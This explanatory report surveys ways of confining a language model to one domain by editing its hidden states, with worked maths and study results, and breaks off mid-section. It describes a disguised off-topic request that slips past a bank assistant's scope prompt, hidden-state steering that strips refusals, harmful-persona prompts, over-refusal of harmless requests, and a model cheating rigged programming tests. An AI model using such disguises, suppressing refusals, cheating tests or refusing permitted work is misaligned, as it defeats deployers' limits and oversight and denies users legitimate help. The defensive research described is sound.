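# Keeping a language model within a domain by constraining its hidden states

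## How a language model can be kept to one domain

A general-purpose language model can write a poem, explain a card fee or work through a physics problem, but a business that deploys one usually wants only a small part of that range. Scoping means making the model answer queries within a chosen subject, its domain, and decline all others. Most developers try to do this with written instructions, further training or a filter on the replies. A less common family of methods edits the long lists of numbers that a running model uses to represent text, so that they stay within limits learned from examples.

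*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) describes a bank's assistant called BankHelper, built by placing a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) before the customer's messages. The prompt allows balance inquiries, card activation and general banking questions, and supplies a fixed apology for everything else. If a customer asks for a poem about the sea, BankHelper should apologise. It should also apologise if the customer disguises the same request as a test of the bank's card-activation messages, asking it to fill in a template field for "greeting, four rhymed lines, maritime theme" and adding that an auditor logs every refusal as a fault.

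Lei and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, generate many disguises of this kind by rewriting exam questions on subjects such as anatomy and astronomy as drop-down menus, ticket labels and compliance checks from the assistant's own line of work. Across 21 assistants, each with its own scope prompt, the same model refused about 70% of the plain off-topic questions and about 4% of the disguised ones. Some commercial models of the time did far better. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, refused over 99% of both.

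### The task

Write Q for the set of all possible queries, D for the queries inside the domain, R for the set of ordinary responses, and ⊥ for a rejection, which is not a member of R. A scoped model is then a function

f: Q → R ∪ {⊥}, with f(q) in R if q is in D, and f(q) = ⊥ if it is not.

*Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2026) gives this definition and also requires that answers inside D stay as good as they were. This requirement separates scoping from plain classification, because a program that sorts queries perfectly still fails if it leaves the model writing worse answers about card fees.

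The definition doesn't specify how to draw the boundary of D, which often differs from the usual boundary of a subject. BankHelper, for example, is limited partly by topic and partly by what it may do with that topic. It may describe a bank's fees but may not advise anyone on loans or investments, although these are ordinarily considered banking subjects.

Two rates measure success. In-domain acceptance is the share of permitted queries that the model answers, and out-of-domain refusal is the share of other queries that it declines. Either is easy to maximise alone, since a model that declines every query has perfect refusal. Declining permitted queries is called over-refusal. Lei and colleagues combine the rates in a harmonic mean, 2AR/(A + R), where A is acceptance and R is refusal averaged over plain and disguised queries. For Llama 3.3 70B, A was 99.6 and R was 37.0, which gives 53.9.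 An ordinary average would give 68, overstating the model's performance. The score does not measure answer quality, which needs a separate test.

### Where a developer can act

The easiest way to keep a language model to one domain is to state the limit in the prompt, because a developer only has to write it. A developer can also fine-tune the model, which adjusts its weights (the numbers set by training) by training it further on examples of good answers and good refusals. Another option is to leave the model unchanged and use a second program to check each reply before the customer sees it, or to check the incoming query. Finally, software can work on the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes afresh for every piece of text. It can read them to decide whether a query is off topic, or it can overwrite them. Mallagundla and Patel (2026) observe in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*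 that most scope control in deployed systems works on text.

The disguised poem shows why a developer might want another method. The developer's instructions and the customer's message reach the model as one run of text, and Delcourt, Baek and colleagues argue in a post on the forum LessWrong that any fragment of that text can gain enough influence to override what came earlier. An edit to the hidden states is not part of the text, so a customer cannot override it by writing new instructions. But the customer's words still determine the hidden states being edited, and a good enough disguise might produce states that resemble those produced by banking questions. The bank must also run the model itself, or have a supplier willing to do the editing, because a service that returns only text gives no access to hidden states.

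### Hidden states, directions and subspaces

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector h of d numbers, where d is usually in the thousands. The vector starts as a stored code for the token and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the vector and those of earlier tokens to compute an update, which it adds to the vector. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is a hidden state, or activation. The model predicts the next token from the final vector, so a change made partway through the stack can change the words it writes. Mallagundla and Patel point out that the model computes a token's hidden state in the same way whether it is reading the token or has just written it. A limit on hidden states can therefore apply to both the customer's question and every word of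 the reply.

Suppose d were only 3 and a hidden state were h = (3, 4, 1). A direction is an arrow of length 1 in the same space, such as u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). To find how far h extends along u, multiply the matching entries and add the results:

h · u = 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 + 1 × 0 = 5.

This is the dot product. For the state (4, −3, 1) it is zero, so that state has no component along u. If u tracked whether a text is about banking, the first state would strongly indicate that it is, and the second would not.

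A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few chosen directions. Combining (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) gives all vectors whose third entry is zero, like the floor of a room. The point in this subspace nearest to h is (3, 4, 0), and moving h there is called projection. In a real model, the directions have to come from data. *Mitigating Manifold Departure* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, uses a typical method. It collects hidden states from many queries, subtracts their average, and keeps the K directions along which the states vary most.

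### Finding a direction and steering along it

To find a single direction, researchers usually run two sets of texts through the model, average the hidden states of each set at one layer, and subtract one average from the other. If banking queries average (4, 5, 1) and other queries average (1, 1, 1), the difference is v = (3, 4, 0), which is five times the direction u above. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used this method to find a direction for a model's default character. They averaged the model's hidden states over ordinary answers and subtracted the average over answers given in roles from a list of 275, such as bard or ghost.

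Steering adds the difference back in while the model generates text:

h' = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. If the request for a poem gives the state (1, 2, 3), then α = 0.5 moves it to (2.5, 4, 3), and its dot product with u rises from 2.2 to 4.7. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) took v from one pair of prompts, for instance one about love and one about hate. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) replaced the single pair with hundreds, which averages out whatever is peculiar to any one of them. That version has become standard, and *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) still uses it almost unchanged.

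The formula is flawed for scoping because it adds the same amount to every hidden state, including those of a customer who is really asking about a card. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) lists among the formula's major limitations that it ignores how much of the behaviour is already present. The choice of the two text sets matters just as much. A vector that separates banking from other subjects pushes the model towards banking as a topic, so a request for a poem would probably produce a poem about overdrafts instead of the ⊥ required by the definition of scoping. To produce an apology, the vector has to capture the decision to decline. Lei and colleagues tried to capture it by running the same banking questions under BankHelper's prompt and under an inverted prompt, with instructions to reject banking questions and accept all others.

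### Sparse autoencoders and reconstruction error

Subtracting averages requires someone to name the concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a dictionary of concepts from a model's hidden states without labels. Its encoder turns h into a much longer list z of features, only a few of which are active at once, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from them. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, give the usual training objective: minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, averaged over many hidden states. The first term penalises a poor copy, the second penalises using many features or large ones, and λ sets the balance. Their SAEs have about 16,000 features per layer, and many features in such dictionaries respond to something a person can recognise. An autoencoder best copies the kind of state it saw in training,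 so a large reconstruction error (the distance between h and ĥ) suggests that a state, perhaps one that somebody has just edited, is unlike anything ordinary text produces.

### Excluding a subject and admitting only one

Restricting a model to a single subject and excluding a harmful subject, such as weapon-making, from an otherwise general model require different methods. Writers on this topic often conflate the two aims. Yunis and colleagues note that a safety filter rejects a small set of queries and accepts a large one, while a scoped model does the reverse.

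To exclude weapons, a developer gathers texts about weapons, finds the directions in the model's hidden states that mark them, and suppresses those directions. The model can still answer queries on other subjects, including ones the developer didn't foresee. To limit the model to banking, the developer needs those unforeseen queries to fail. No collection of off-topic examples can cover every other subject, including poems, chess openings and Peruvian tax law, so the limit has to rest on a description of banking itself. Delcourt and colleagues borrow this principle from information security, where a well-run system blocks access by default and grants narrow exceptions.

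Blocking by default disrupts the model more than excluding a single subject does. If the hidden state has 4,096 dimensions and ten directions describe the subject, excluding that subject by projection deletes ten dimensions and leaves 4,086. Admitting only that subject keeps ten and deletes 4,086, and the deleted dimensions have to carry grammar, the customer's name and the format of the reply along with any poetry. Lu and colleagues found that the directions distinguishing one persona from another accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in hidden states during ordinary chat, and they suppose that the rest holds content and syntax. This gives a rough sense of the scale, though they measured character rather than subject matter.

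Most published tests concern exclusion or the control of a trait such as tone. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) finds that researchers often evaluate steering on a few behaviours, such as sentiment, safety and personas. Applying these results to keeping a model within one domain is an inference, and the arithmetic above is a reason to be wary of it.

There are exceptions. *Steering to Say No* (2026) applies steering to models that take images as well as text, and makes them refuse queries outside a configured scope while answering those within it. Lei and colleagues tried their inverted-prompt vector on BankHelper itself, with three small or mid-sized models:

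| Model | In-domain acceptance | Refusal of plain off-topic queries | Refusal of disguised queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 80% → 80% | 70% → 98% | 0% → 6% |
| Phi-4 15B | 94% → 94% | 95% → 97% | 66% → 74% |
| Qwen3 4B | 97% → 91% | 50% → 70% | 24% → 45% |

Every refusal rate rose, and only Qwen3's acceptance rate fell. However, these figures are for the best layer and strength found in a search over many, and the percentages are consistent with samples of only about sixty off-topic queries of each kind. After steering, Ministral would still have written the disguised poem more than nine times in ten. Lei and colleagues judged that steering brought little benefit.

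### The competing views

Advocates of projection hold that each subject occupies its own subspace, so confining hidden states to the permitted subspace, or deleting a forbidden one, prevents the model from addressing other subjects. Clamping is a narrower intervention that keeps the values of a few relevant directions or SAE features within limits. For example, Lu and colleagues' activation capping changes a hidden state only when its component along one direction leaves the normal range. Strong edits may create hidden states that no real text would produce, so reconstruction-bounded steering uses a learned model of normal states to limit or repair each edit.

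Opponents of all these views argue that prompts, fine-tuning and output checks can keep a model within a domain without using its hidden states. A last group agrees with the earlier views that the hidden states hold the useful signal, but would read them without changing the model's computation. Shaheen and Mendelson, for instance, learn from permitted text alone how active features usually follow one another from layer to layer, then score each query by how far it departs from that pattern.

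## The case for projecting hidden states onto a learned subspace

A system prompt limits a model only as far as the model follows it, and an output check can act only on text that already exists. Projection changes the hidden states that the model uses to compute its next word. Advocates argue that if those states no longer contain the information that identifies a request for a poem, the remaining layers lack what they need to write one, however the customer worded the request.

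In *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) make this argument about abusive language. In one of their examples, Mistral 7B, an open model, continues the words "So, I'm starting to think she's full" with an obscenity. A filter on incoming text would find nothing to block in those words. They also argue that prompts and output filters don't remove the model's tendency to produce such text, so a cleverly worded message can bring it out again.

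The argument holds only if the subject occupies a subspace that a developer can find, and if the later layers cannot rebuild what the projection deleted.

### Keeping the wanted subspace

To confine the bank's assistant to banking, a developer would take four steps:

1. Run a few thousand permitted queries through the model and save the hidden state of each at one chosen layer.
2. Average the saved states to get μ, and subtract μ from each of them.
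3. Compute the covariance matrix R = (1/n) Σ (hᵢ − μ)(hᵢ − μ)ᵀ, a d × d table of how the entries vary together. Its eigenvectors are the principal directions, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the states along one of them. The k directions with the largest variances become the columns of a matrix U.
4. While the model runs, replace every hidden state at that layer with

h' = μ + UUᵀ(h − μ).

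Uᵀ(h − μ) is a list of k dot products, one for each retained direction, and multiplying by U converts them back to a d-dimensional vector. This is a hard projection because it either keeps a direction whole or deletes it.

Suppose that hidden states for banking text average (4, 5, 1) and vary only in their first two entries, and that a request for a poem gives (1, 2, 3). Subtracting the average leaves (−3, −3, 2), the projection sets the final 2 to 0, and adding the average back gives (1, 2, 1). The third entry now has its usual banking value, but the first two are as far from the average as before because a subspace is unbounded. Keeping the state near ordinary banking text would require a bounded region. The projection also doesn't make the model decline the request. The model continues generating from the altered state, so the developer would need a separate rule for declining, such as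 refusing whenever the removed part is large.

The choice of centre affects how much a projection preserves. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, fitted 20 directions to texts from one side of a contrast, such as positive reviews. They measured how much of the difference between the two sides those directions preserved in held-out texts. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, directions centred on the positive reviews' own average preserved 52% of the squared difference, while directions with a centre shared by positive and negative reviews preserved 78%. Across five models and three contrasts, directions fitted to one side and centred on its own average preserved between 11% and 94%.

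If banking behaves like these contrasts, a projection fitted only to banking queries might preserve anywhere from a small part to nearly all of what distinguishes other subjects from banking. Centring on the banking average should at least preserve less of it than centring on an average shared with other subjects.

### Removing the unwanted subspace

The removing form is

h' = h − UUᵀh,

where the columns of U now describe a subject to exclude. If U contained only the direction (0, 0, 1), the state (1, 2, 3) would become (1, 2, 0). Zero may itself be an unusual value for that entry, and a centred version, h − UUᵀ(h − μ), sets it to its average instead. With centring, keeping k directions is mathematically the same as removing the other d − k. In practice the two differ in which directions the developer has to identify and in what a mistake costs.

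Most published work removes a subspace rather than projecting onto one, probably because mistakes in removal do less damage. If a developer removing toxic language overlooks one direction, some toxicity remains but the model otherwise works as before, whereas a developer who keeps only a banking subspace and overlooks a direction that banking answers need deletes it from every reply. Deleting a few random directions usually does little damage. *LEACE* (2023) reports that erasing a small random subspace at every layer left the predictions of LLaMA 7B, an early Meta model, unchanged to two decimal places. Harm is also easier to score than whether a reply stays within the domain, since ready-made classifiers exist for toxic text but not for one bank's list of permitted questions.

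Singh and colleagues use a projection to remove a toxic subspace from the hidden states. To find this subspace, they took 2,000 prompts likely to draw toxic text, let the model continue them, and scored each continuation with a toxicity classifier. They then removed one token at a time and marked a token as toxic if removing it lowered the score enough. For each toxic token, they computed a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the final hidden state would most raise that token's probability. The principal directions of these gradients formed the toxic subspace.

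They preferred gradients because the directions that separate toxic from harmless states may correlate with toxicity without causing it. The same objection applies to the third step of the banking recipe, because banking queries may vary most in length or politeness, and U would then describe those.

At run time, Singh and colleagues computed h' = h − βUUᵀh, where β sets how much of the component to remove. The toxicity figures below are average classifier scores out of 100. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

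| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.4 → 31.4 | 7.7 → 9.2 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 39.3 → 25.9 | 9.0 → 12.2 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50.9 → 36.2 | 13.4 → 15.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 54.3 → 53.9 | 30.0 → 30.2 |

Average accuracy on seven reasoning and comprehension tests barely changed. But Mistral's result came from β = 0.5, which removes only half of the toxic component. Perplexity rose sharply when β exceeded about 0.7, so a complete projection (β = 1) would have damaged the text. Applying the edit only when a classifier predicted toxicity worked better on both measures, with toxicity at 28.6 and perplexity at 8.6.

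The study does not test the claim about later layers, because the edit worked best at the last layer. The only step after that layer is the matrix that turns the hidden state into a score for each possible token, so the edit amounts to a fixed change in that matrix. The same kind of edit had little effect at early and middle layers. Singh and colleagues infer that those layers influence toxic output only weakly and indirectly, but the later layers may also have rebuilt what the edit deleted.

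CALM, a method from Belo, Soares and Guimaraes (2025), in *Keep Calm and Avoid Harmful Content*, also works on the last layer. Belo and colleagues collected 4,000 harmful prompts, each with a compliant and a refusing answer, along with ordinary answers to everyday prompts. They first whitened the hidden states, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions and no two directions vary together. After removing the average of the ordinary answers, they found the principal directions of the compliant answers and of the refusing ones. A rotation Q then lined up each direction with its own coordinate axis. To edit a state, CALM whitens and rotates it, sets the harmful coordinates to zero and reverses the earlier steps:

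h' = μ + W⁻¹Q⁻¹PQW(h − μ),

where W does the whitening and P is a diagonal matrix with zeros for the harmful axes and ones elsewhere.

One test measured how often a model gave a harmful answer a higher probability than a harmless answer to the same question. For Llama 3 8B before assistant training, CALM with 20 harmful directions cut the rate from 78% to 45%, while ProFS, an earlier method that projects a model's weights, cut it to 58%. However, CALM also doubled perplexity on harmless answers, from 5.3 to 10.6. For the assistant version, CALM lowered the rate from 22% to 20% at best, and with 20 directions it raised the rate to 25%.

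Belo and colleagues also had a larger model judge how harmful the edited models' text was. CALM improved on the unedited model in all 12 comparisons for the Llama family, 6 of 8 for Microsoft's Phi-3 and 5 of 12 for Gemma. Some of its axes mixed subjects. In one Gemma model, positive values on a single axis stood for identity theft and negative values for bomb-making.

Both studies tested their methods on harmful content, and neither tried to make the model refuse. Belo and colleagues say they wanted to make the content of an answer harmless instead of refusing outright. BankHelper has to refuse requests outside its domain, such as a request for a poem, even when they contain nothing harmful to remove.

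### Least-squares concept erasure

A removing projection may delete too little, leaving the subject detectable, or too much. *LEACE* gives an exact solution for one definition of "detectable". Each text has a label, such as banking or not banking, and a linear classifier guesses the label from a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries. *LEACE* proves that no such classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, under any convex loss function, if and only if the two groups of texts have the same average hidden state.

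Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the hidden states least on average:

h' = h − W⁺PW(h − μ).

W again whitens the state, P projects onto the whitened directions that vary with the label, and W⁺ undoes the whitening.

Suppose that states have two entries after centring, and that banking texts average (1, 0) and other texts (−1, 0). The averages differ only in the first entry, which has variance 2. The second entry has variance 1, and the covariance between the two is 0.5. The ordinary removing projection sets the first entry to zero, so (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). LEACE sets it to half the second entry, which is the best linear estimate of the first entry from the second, so (3, 2) becomes (1, 2). Both edits make the group averages equal, but the mean squared change is 2 for ordinary projection and 1.75 for LEACE, because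 LEACE keeps the part of the first entry that can be predicted linearly from the second.

*LEACE* tests the method on gender and parts of speech, which are neither domains nor harms. Erasing gender from the hidden states of BERT, an older language model, reduced the accuracy of gender classifiers to chance, while accuracy at predicting a person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. To erase parts of speech, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Iterative nullspace projection, an earlier method that repeatedly trains a classifier and deletes the direction it uses, removed 360 dimensions and still left some of the information.

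Removing a small number of dimensions can still make a model's predictions much worse. Erasing part-of-speech information at every layer raised LLaMA 7B's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. A model that predicted from token frequencies alone, without context, would have an error of 2.90. Removing a subject that shares directions with grammar could therefore greatly increase prediction error, even if the subject has few directions.

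The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, but a model's layers are nonlinear, and *LEACE* conjectures that blocking every nonlinear method without damaging the states is generally intractable. The guarantee also assumes that the averages are known exactly. In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) estimated them from 120 examples per personality trait. On fresh examples, newly trained classifiers still identified the trait 66% of the time, down from 89% (chance was 50%). Even when the averages are equal, a linear score can rank members of one group above members of the other more often than chance, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out.

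LEACE is awkward for scoping in any case, because erasing the label "banking or not" would delete the signal that BankHelper needs in order to decline. A developer could instead erase information about particular other subjects, but would need a list of them all. A later method, SPLINCE, may help where a forbidden subject correlates with the permitted task. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes it as keeping LEACE's guarantee while preserving the covariance between the hidden states and the task's label.

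### Conceptors

A hard projection needs a cut-off. With k = 10, it keeps all of the tenth direction and none of the eleventh, even if their variances are almost equal. A conceptor is a soft projection, which keeps a fraction of each direction according to its variance. Jaeger (2014), in *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors*, devised it for recurrent networks, an older design that carries one state forward from step to step. The aim was to let one network store many patterns and switch between them.

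Write xᵢ = hᵢ − μ for the centred states. The conceptor is the matrix C that minimises

(1/n) Σ ‖xᵢ − Cxᵢ‖² + α⁻²‖C‖²,

where ‖C‖² is the sum of the squared entries of C. The first term penalises a poor copy of the training states. Alone, it would allow C to be the identity matrix, which copies everything. The second term makes copying costly, so C reproduces a direction only if the states use it enough.

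In terms of the covariance matrix R, the first term equals the trace of (I − C)R(I − C)ᵀ. Setting the derivative of the whole expression to zero gives

−2(I − C)R + 2α⁻²C = 0,

so C(R + α⁻²I) = R, and therefore

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹.

C has the same principal directions as R. Along a direction with variance σ, C multiplies the state by a gain of σ/(σ + α⁻²). If three directions have variances of 9, 1 and 0.01 and α = 1, the gains are 0.9, 0.5 and about 0.01. A state that differs from the average by 2 in each direction ends up differing by 1.8, 1 and about 0.02.

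The number α is called the aperture, and widening it lets more through:

| Variance | Gain at α = 0.1 | Gain at α = 1 | Gain at α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

### Combining domains

*Conceptors* (2014), a short introduction to the idea, presents these matrices both as filters on a network's state and as objects of logical operations. NOT reverses the gains:

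NOT C = I − C,

so gains of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01 become 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99. AND keeps what two conceptors both keep:

A AND B = (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹.

If A and B share a direction and have gains a and b along it, A AND B has a gain of 1/(1/a + 1/b − 1) along that direction. Two gains of 0.9 give 0.82, while gains of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.10. A OR B can be computed as NOT (NOT A AND NOT B). An assistant for banking and insurance would need OR, because AND would keep only what the two subjects have in common.

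BankHelper may discuss fees but may not give investment advice, so its developer might combine two conceptors as banking AND NOT investment. This can be computed from the two matrices without the original queries. If a direction has a gain of 0.9 for banking and 0.1 for investment, NOT turns the 0.1 into 0.9 and the combined gain is 0.82. If both gains are 0.9, the combined gain is only 0.10. This removes investment talk, but it also removes everything else the two subjects share, including grammar and numbers, because the arithmetic treats harmless and forbidden shared content alike.

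*Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested such a combination on Gemma 2 2B with 300 multiple-choice questions about political priorities. Each question offered an answer about abortion, one about LGBTQ rights, one about both and one about neither. Applying "abortion AND NOT LGBTQ rights" raised the average probability of the abortion-only answer from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered the probability of the LGBTQ-only answer from 0.31 to 0.22. Both shifts were in the intended direction, but limiting a model to customer service would require far larger ones.

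### What happened when researchers applied conceptors

Most published attempts to keep a wanted subspace in a language model use conceptors. None of the studies below tested a domain limit or measured refusals of off-topic queries. One test projected Llama 3's hidden states onto the subspace of a single text, and the rest of the evidence on keeping a subspace comes from other tasks.

Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, made the first attempt to steer a language model in this way. They gave GPT-J, a model from 2021, a word and used h' = βCh to make it perform a task such as supplying the antonym. They built C from the hidden states of prompts that demonstrated the task. Steering by simple addition, they found, did worse on every task:

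| Task | Addition | Addition, centred | Conceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 21% | 31% | 52% |
| Country to capital | 32% | 64% | 82% |
| English to French | 19% | 34% | 59% |
| Present to past tense | 70% | 83% | 92% |

These accuracies are for each method's best layer and settings. Combining two tasks' conceptors with AND also beat averaging their steering vectors on all three pairs of tasks tried. This shows that a conceptor can capture enough of a simple task to make the model perform it, though a one-word answer is a lenient test of whether the rest of the model still works.

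*Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, published in May 2026, tested longer text. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues built conceptors for sentiment, politics and depression, using 100 pairs of contrasting sentences for each. On 500 new prompts, Gemma 2 9B's reply scored higher on sentiment than its ordinary reply 72% of the time when steered with conceptors, compared with 61% when steered by addition. For depression, the figures were 57% and 55%.

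Addition made replies run to more than twice their usual length, which usually meant repetitive nonsense, in 58% of settings. Steering by a difference of averages did so in 30%. The conceptor did so in 13% of settings when the edited state was blended with the original, and in 38% when it replaced the original outright. Replacement is the version closest to a true retaining projection. Blending was safer partly because it often had little effect. At its median setting on Gemma 2 2B, it raised the sentiment score on only 40% of prompts, compared with 52% for replacement.

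Conceptors can also be credited with changes they didn't cause. Razdan and Balamurugan examined a version meant to remove a trait such as sycophancy, h' = m + β(I − C)(h − m), where m is the average state for that trait. They used β = 2 and an aperture of α = 0.05, the settings from Postmus and Abreu's work on GPT-J. At that aperture the largest gain in C was 0.17, so I − C scaled that direction by 0.83, and doubling by β raised the factor to 1.66. In all 21 combinations of model and trait, the edit amplified h − m in every direction, including those it was supposed to suppress.

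Razdan and Balamurugan then repeated the edit without C, keeping the centre and the doubling. For the four traits they compared, this changed the average trait scores by at most about 5 points out of 100, and none of the differences was statistically distinguishable from zero. Classifiers trained afresh on states edited with the soft filter could still detect a trait with 89% accuracy, because a classifier can undo a shrinkage to a tenth by multiplying its weight by ten. The language model's later layers have fixed weights and cannot adjust in that way, so a soft filter with a wider aperture might still change what the model writes.

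The clearest success for retention comes from robotics. In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered models that take camera images and an instruction and output movements. From 15 attempts at each task, they built one conceptor for successes and another for failures, then combined them as success AND NOT failure and blended the steered state with the original. On ten long kitchen tasks, this raised one model's success rate from 43% to 76%. Keeping the success subspace without subtracting failure gave 63%, and adding a steering vector instead gave 47%. On a second set of kitchen tasks, with layouts that changed every time, subtracting failure did not help. The success rate rose from 40% to 55% with the subtraction and to 56% without it.

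Miao and colleagues also found that a model can fail in similar ways on different tasks, and that in such cases a conceptor built for one task could improve the model's performance on another. Off-topic queries to a bank may have no such shared structure to subtract, since they have little in common except that they are not about banking.

### Fewer dimensions as a defence

Another line of work reduces the number of dimensions available to the model. Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, start from an attack by someone with access to a model's hidden states. The attacker finds the direction that marks a request as safe or harmful and steers the hidden states along it, so that the model stops refusing harmful requests. They observe that such directions are clearer in models whose hidden states have more dimensions. In their tests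 on emotion, linear classifiers did noticeably better in models with more than about 2,000 dimensions. The attacker therefore exploits the same structure that makes projection possible.

Their main defence, called Bottleneck, inserts a pair of matrices between two layers. The first compresses the hidden state to half its length, and the second expands it again. Unlike the projections above, Bottleneck requires fine-tuning, on harmful prompts paired with refusals and ordinary prompts paired with normal answers. The table gives refusal rates under attack for the original model, the model after fine-tuning alone, and the model with Bottleneck.

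| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3% / 55% / 95% | 100% / 99% / 30% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 41% / 0% / 82% | 62% / 75% / 41% |
| Qwen2 7B | 11% / 8% / 23% | 91% / 98% / 74% |

This is also a test of harm, and it assumes an attacker who can edit hidden states, which a bank's customer cannot do. The defence largely restored refusals in Llama 2 and Gemma but did little for Qwen2. Even in the best result, Llama 2 refused three in ten harmless requests.

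Teo and colleagues also tried the fast Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform, a fixed compression that roughly preserves the distances between vectors. In each layer, they applied it to one attention head, a component that draws on earlier tokens. Llama 2 then refused 94% of harmful requests under attack, but it did well only on text resembling its fine-tuning data. It did very poorly at writing database queries, summarising conversations and solving school mathematics problems. The compression had narrowed the model's abilities, but not to a domain that a developer had chosen. Teo and colleagues suggest that it destroyed too much of what the model knew.

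## The case for clamping and learned limits

Retaining projections and additive steering both edit the hidden states of ordinary banking questions as well as those of off-topic requests. Advocates of clamping want to leave the states of ordinary questions, such as one about a failed card payment, unchanged. They measure how far a state extends along a few directions, use examples to set limits on those measurements, and edit the state only when a measurement crosses its limit.

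Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, give three reasons for preferring this approach. Small edits are less likely to produce states that make the model write nonsense. If each edit carries some risk of a side effect, editing fewer tokens lowers the total risk over a long reply. And once a developer has bounded the states along a direction, they have a smaller range of behaviour to check. The first two reasons assume that normal states rarely cross the limits, which depends on where the developer sets them.

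### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues applied this idea to the Assistant Axis, their direction for a model's default character. Their rule is

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0),

where v is the axis, scaled to length 1 and pointing towards the default character, and τ is the threshold. Suppose that h · v = 2 and τ = 5. The minimum of −3 and 0 is −3, and subtracting −3v means adding 3v. Since v · v = 1, the new dot product is exactly 5. If h · v had been 7, the minimum of 2 and 0 would have been 0, and the state would have passed unchanged. Despite its name, this cap is a lower limit. Replacing min with max turns it into an upper one.

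The edit changes the hidden state only along v. If v is the banking direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the state (2, 1, 7) has a dot product of 2 with it, and the edit changes the state to (3.8, 3.4, 7), which has a dot product of 5. The third entry stays at 7, whereas projecting the state onto the plane of the first two entries would have set it to 0.

To find the axis, Lu and colleagues wrote five system prompts for each of their 275 roles and asked 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. They used a second language model to discard answers in which the first did not play the role, then computed a separate axis for each layer. To choose τ, they computed the dot products for 912,000 sampled responses, some in the default character and some in a role, and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of these values as thresholds. The 25th gave the best balance between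 preventing harm and preserving ability.

The paper also reports that this percentile is close to the value for an average default response. If so, many ordinary responses, perhaps half, fall below the threshold, and the cap edits those too. The edits are probably small, but the limit is tighter than the phrase "outside the normal range" suggests.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses a different kind of threshold, a lower limit on the cosine between the hidden state and a direction for coherent English, so the state's length has no effect. It records the cosines while a model describes a concept in plain English and while the model acts the concept out, then places the limit midway between the tails of the two distributions. A bank could do the same with banking text and other text, but it would have to decide which other text to use.

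Capping a single layer had little useful effect. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Lu and colleagues tested these settings on 1,100 prompts that give the model a harmful persona and then ask a matching question. Capping reduced the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), MMLU Pro (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence).

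The 60% is a relative reduction. Without protection, these prompts succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, so with it roughly a quarter to a third would still succeed. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold using the same measures they report, which tends to make the result look better than it is.

They also replayed whole conversations with the cap on. In one, a simulated user in distress told Llama about wanting to leave the world behind. The uncapped model endorsed the idea, while the capped model identified the messages as signs of serious distress. In another, the user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information. The capped model still took the role, but it refused the user's requests or suggested lawful alternatives.

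The role-play itself continued, which matters to a developer who wants to limit subject matter. The Assistant Axis tracks character, and a model can write a poem about the sea in its default character. Lu and colleagues found that requests for bounded tasks and practical instructions keep a model near the default end of the axis, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature move it away. The disguised poem request from the start of the report is worded as a form-filling task, so a cap on this axis would probably not block it. BankHelper would need a different direction that separates permitted replies from others.

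Lu and colleagues list several limitations. They studied three open models, none at the frontier and none using a reasoning mode, and used other language models to simulate the users. Their list of roles is surely incomplete. They also think a single straight direction probably misses part of the default character, and they leave the use of capping in a commercial product as an open problem.

### Capping compared with addition and prompting

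Meek and colleagues tested whether sparing normal states gives better results. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, a newer Alibaba model, programming tasks with deliberately wrong tests, so that the model could pass only by cheating. From 24 earlier transcripts they computed a direction that separates sentences in which the model planned to cheat from sentences in which it declined. They then applied an upper limit at one layer to every token of the model's reasoning:

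h ← h − max(0, h · v − τ) v.

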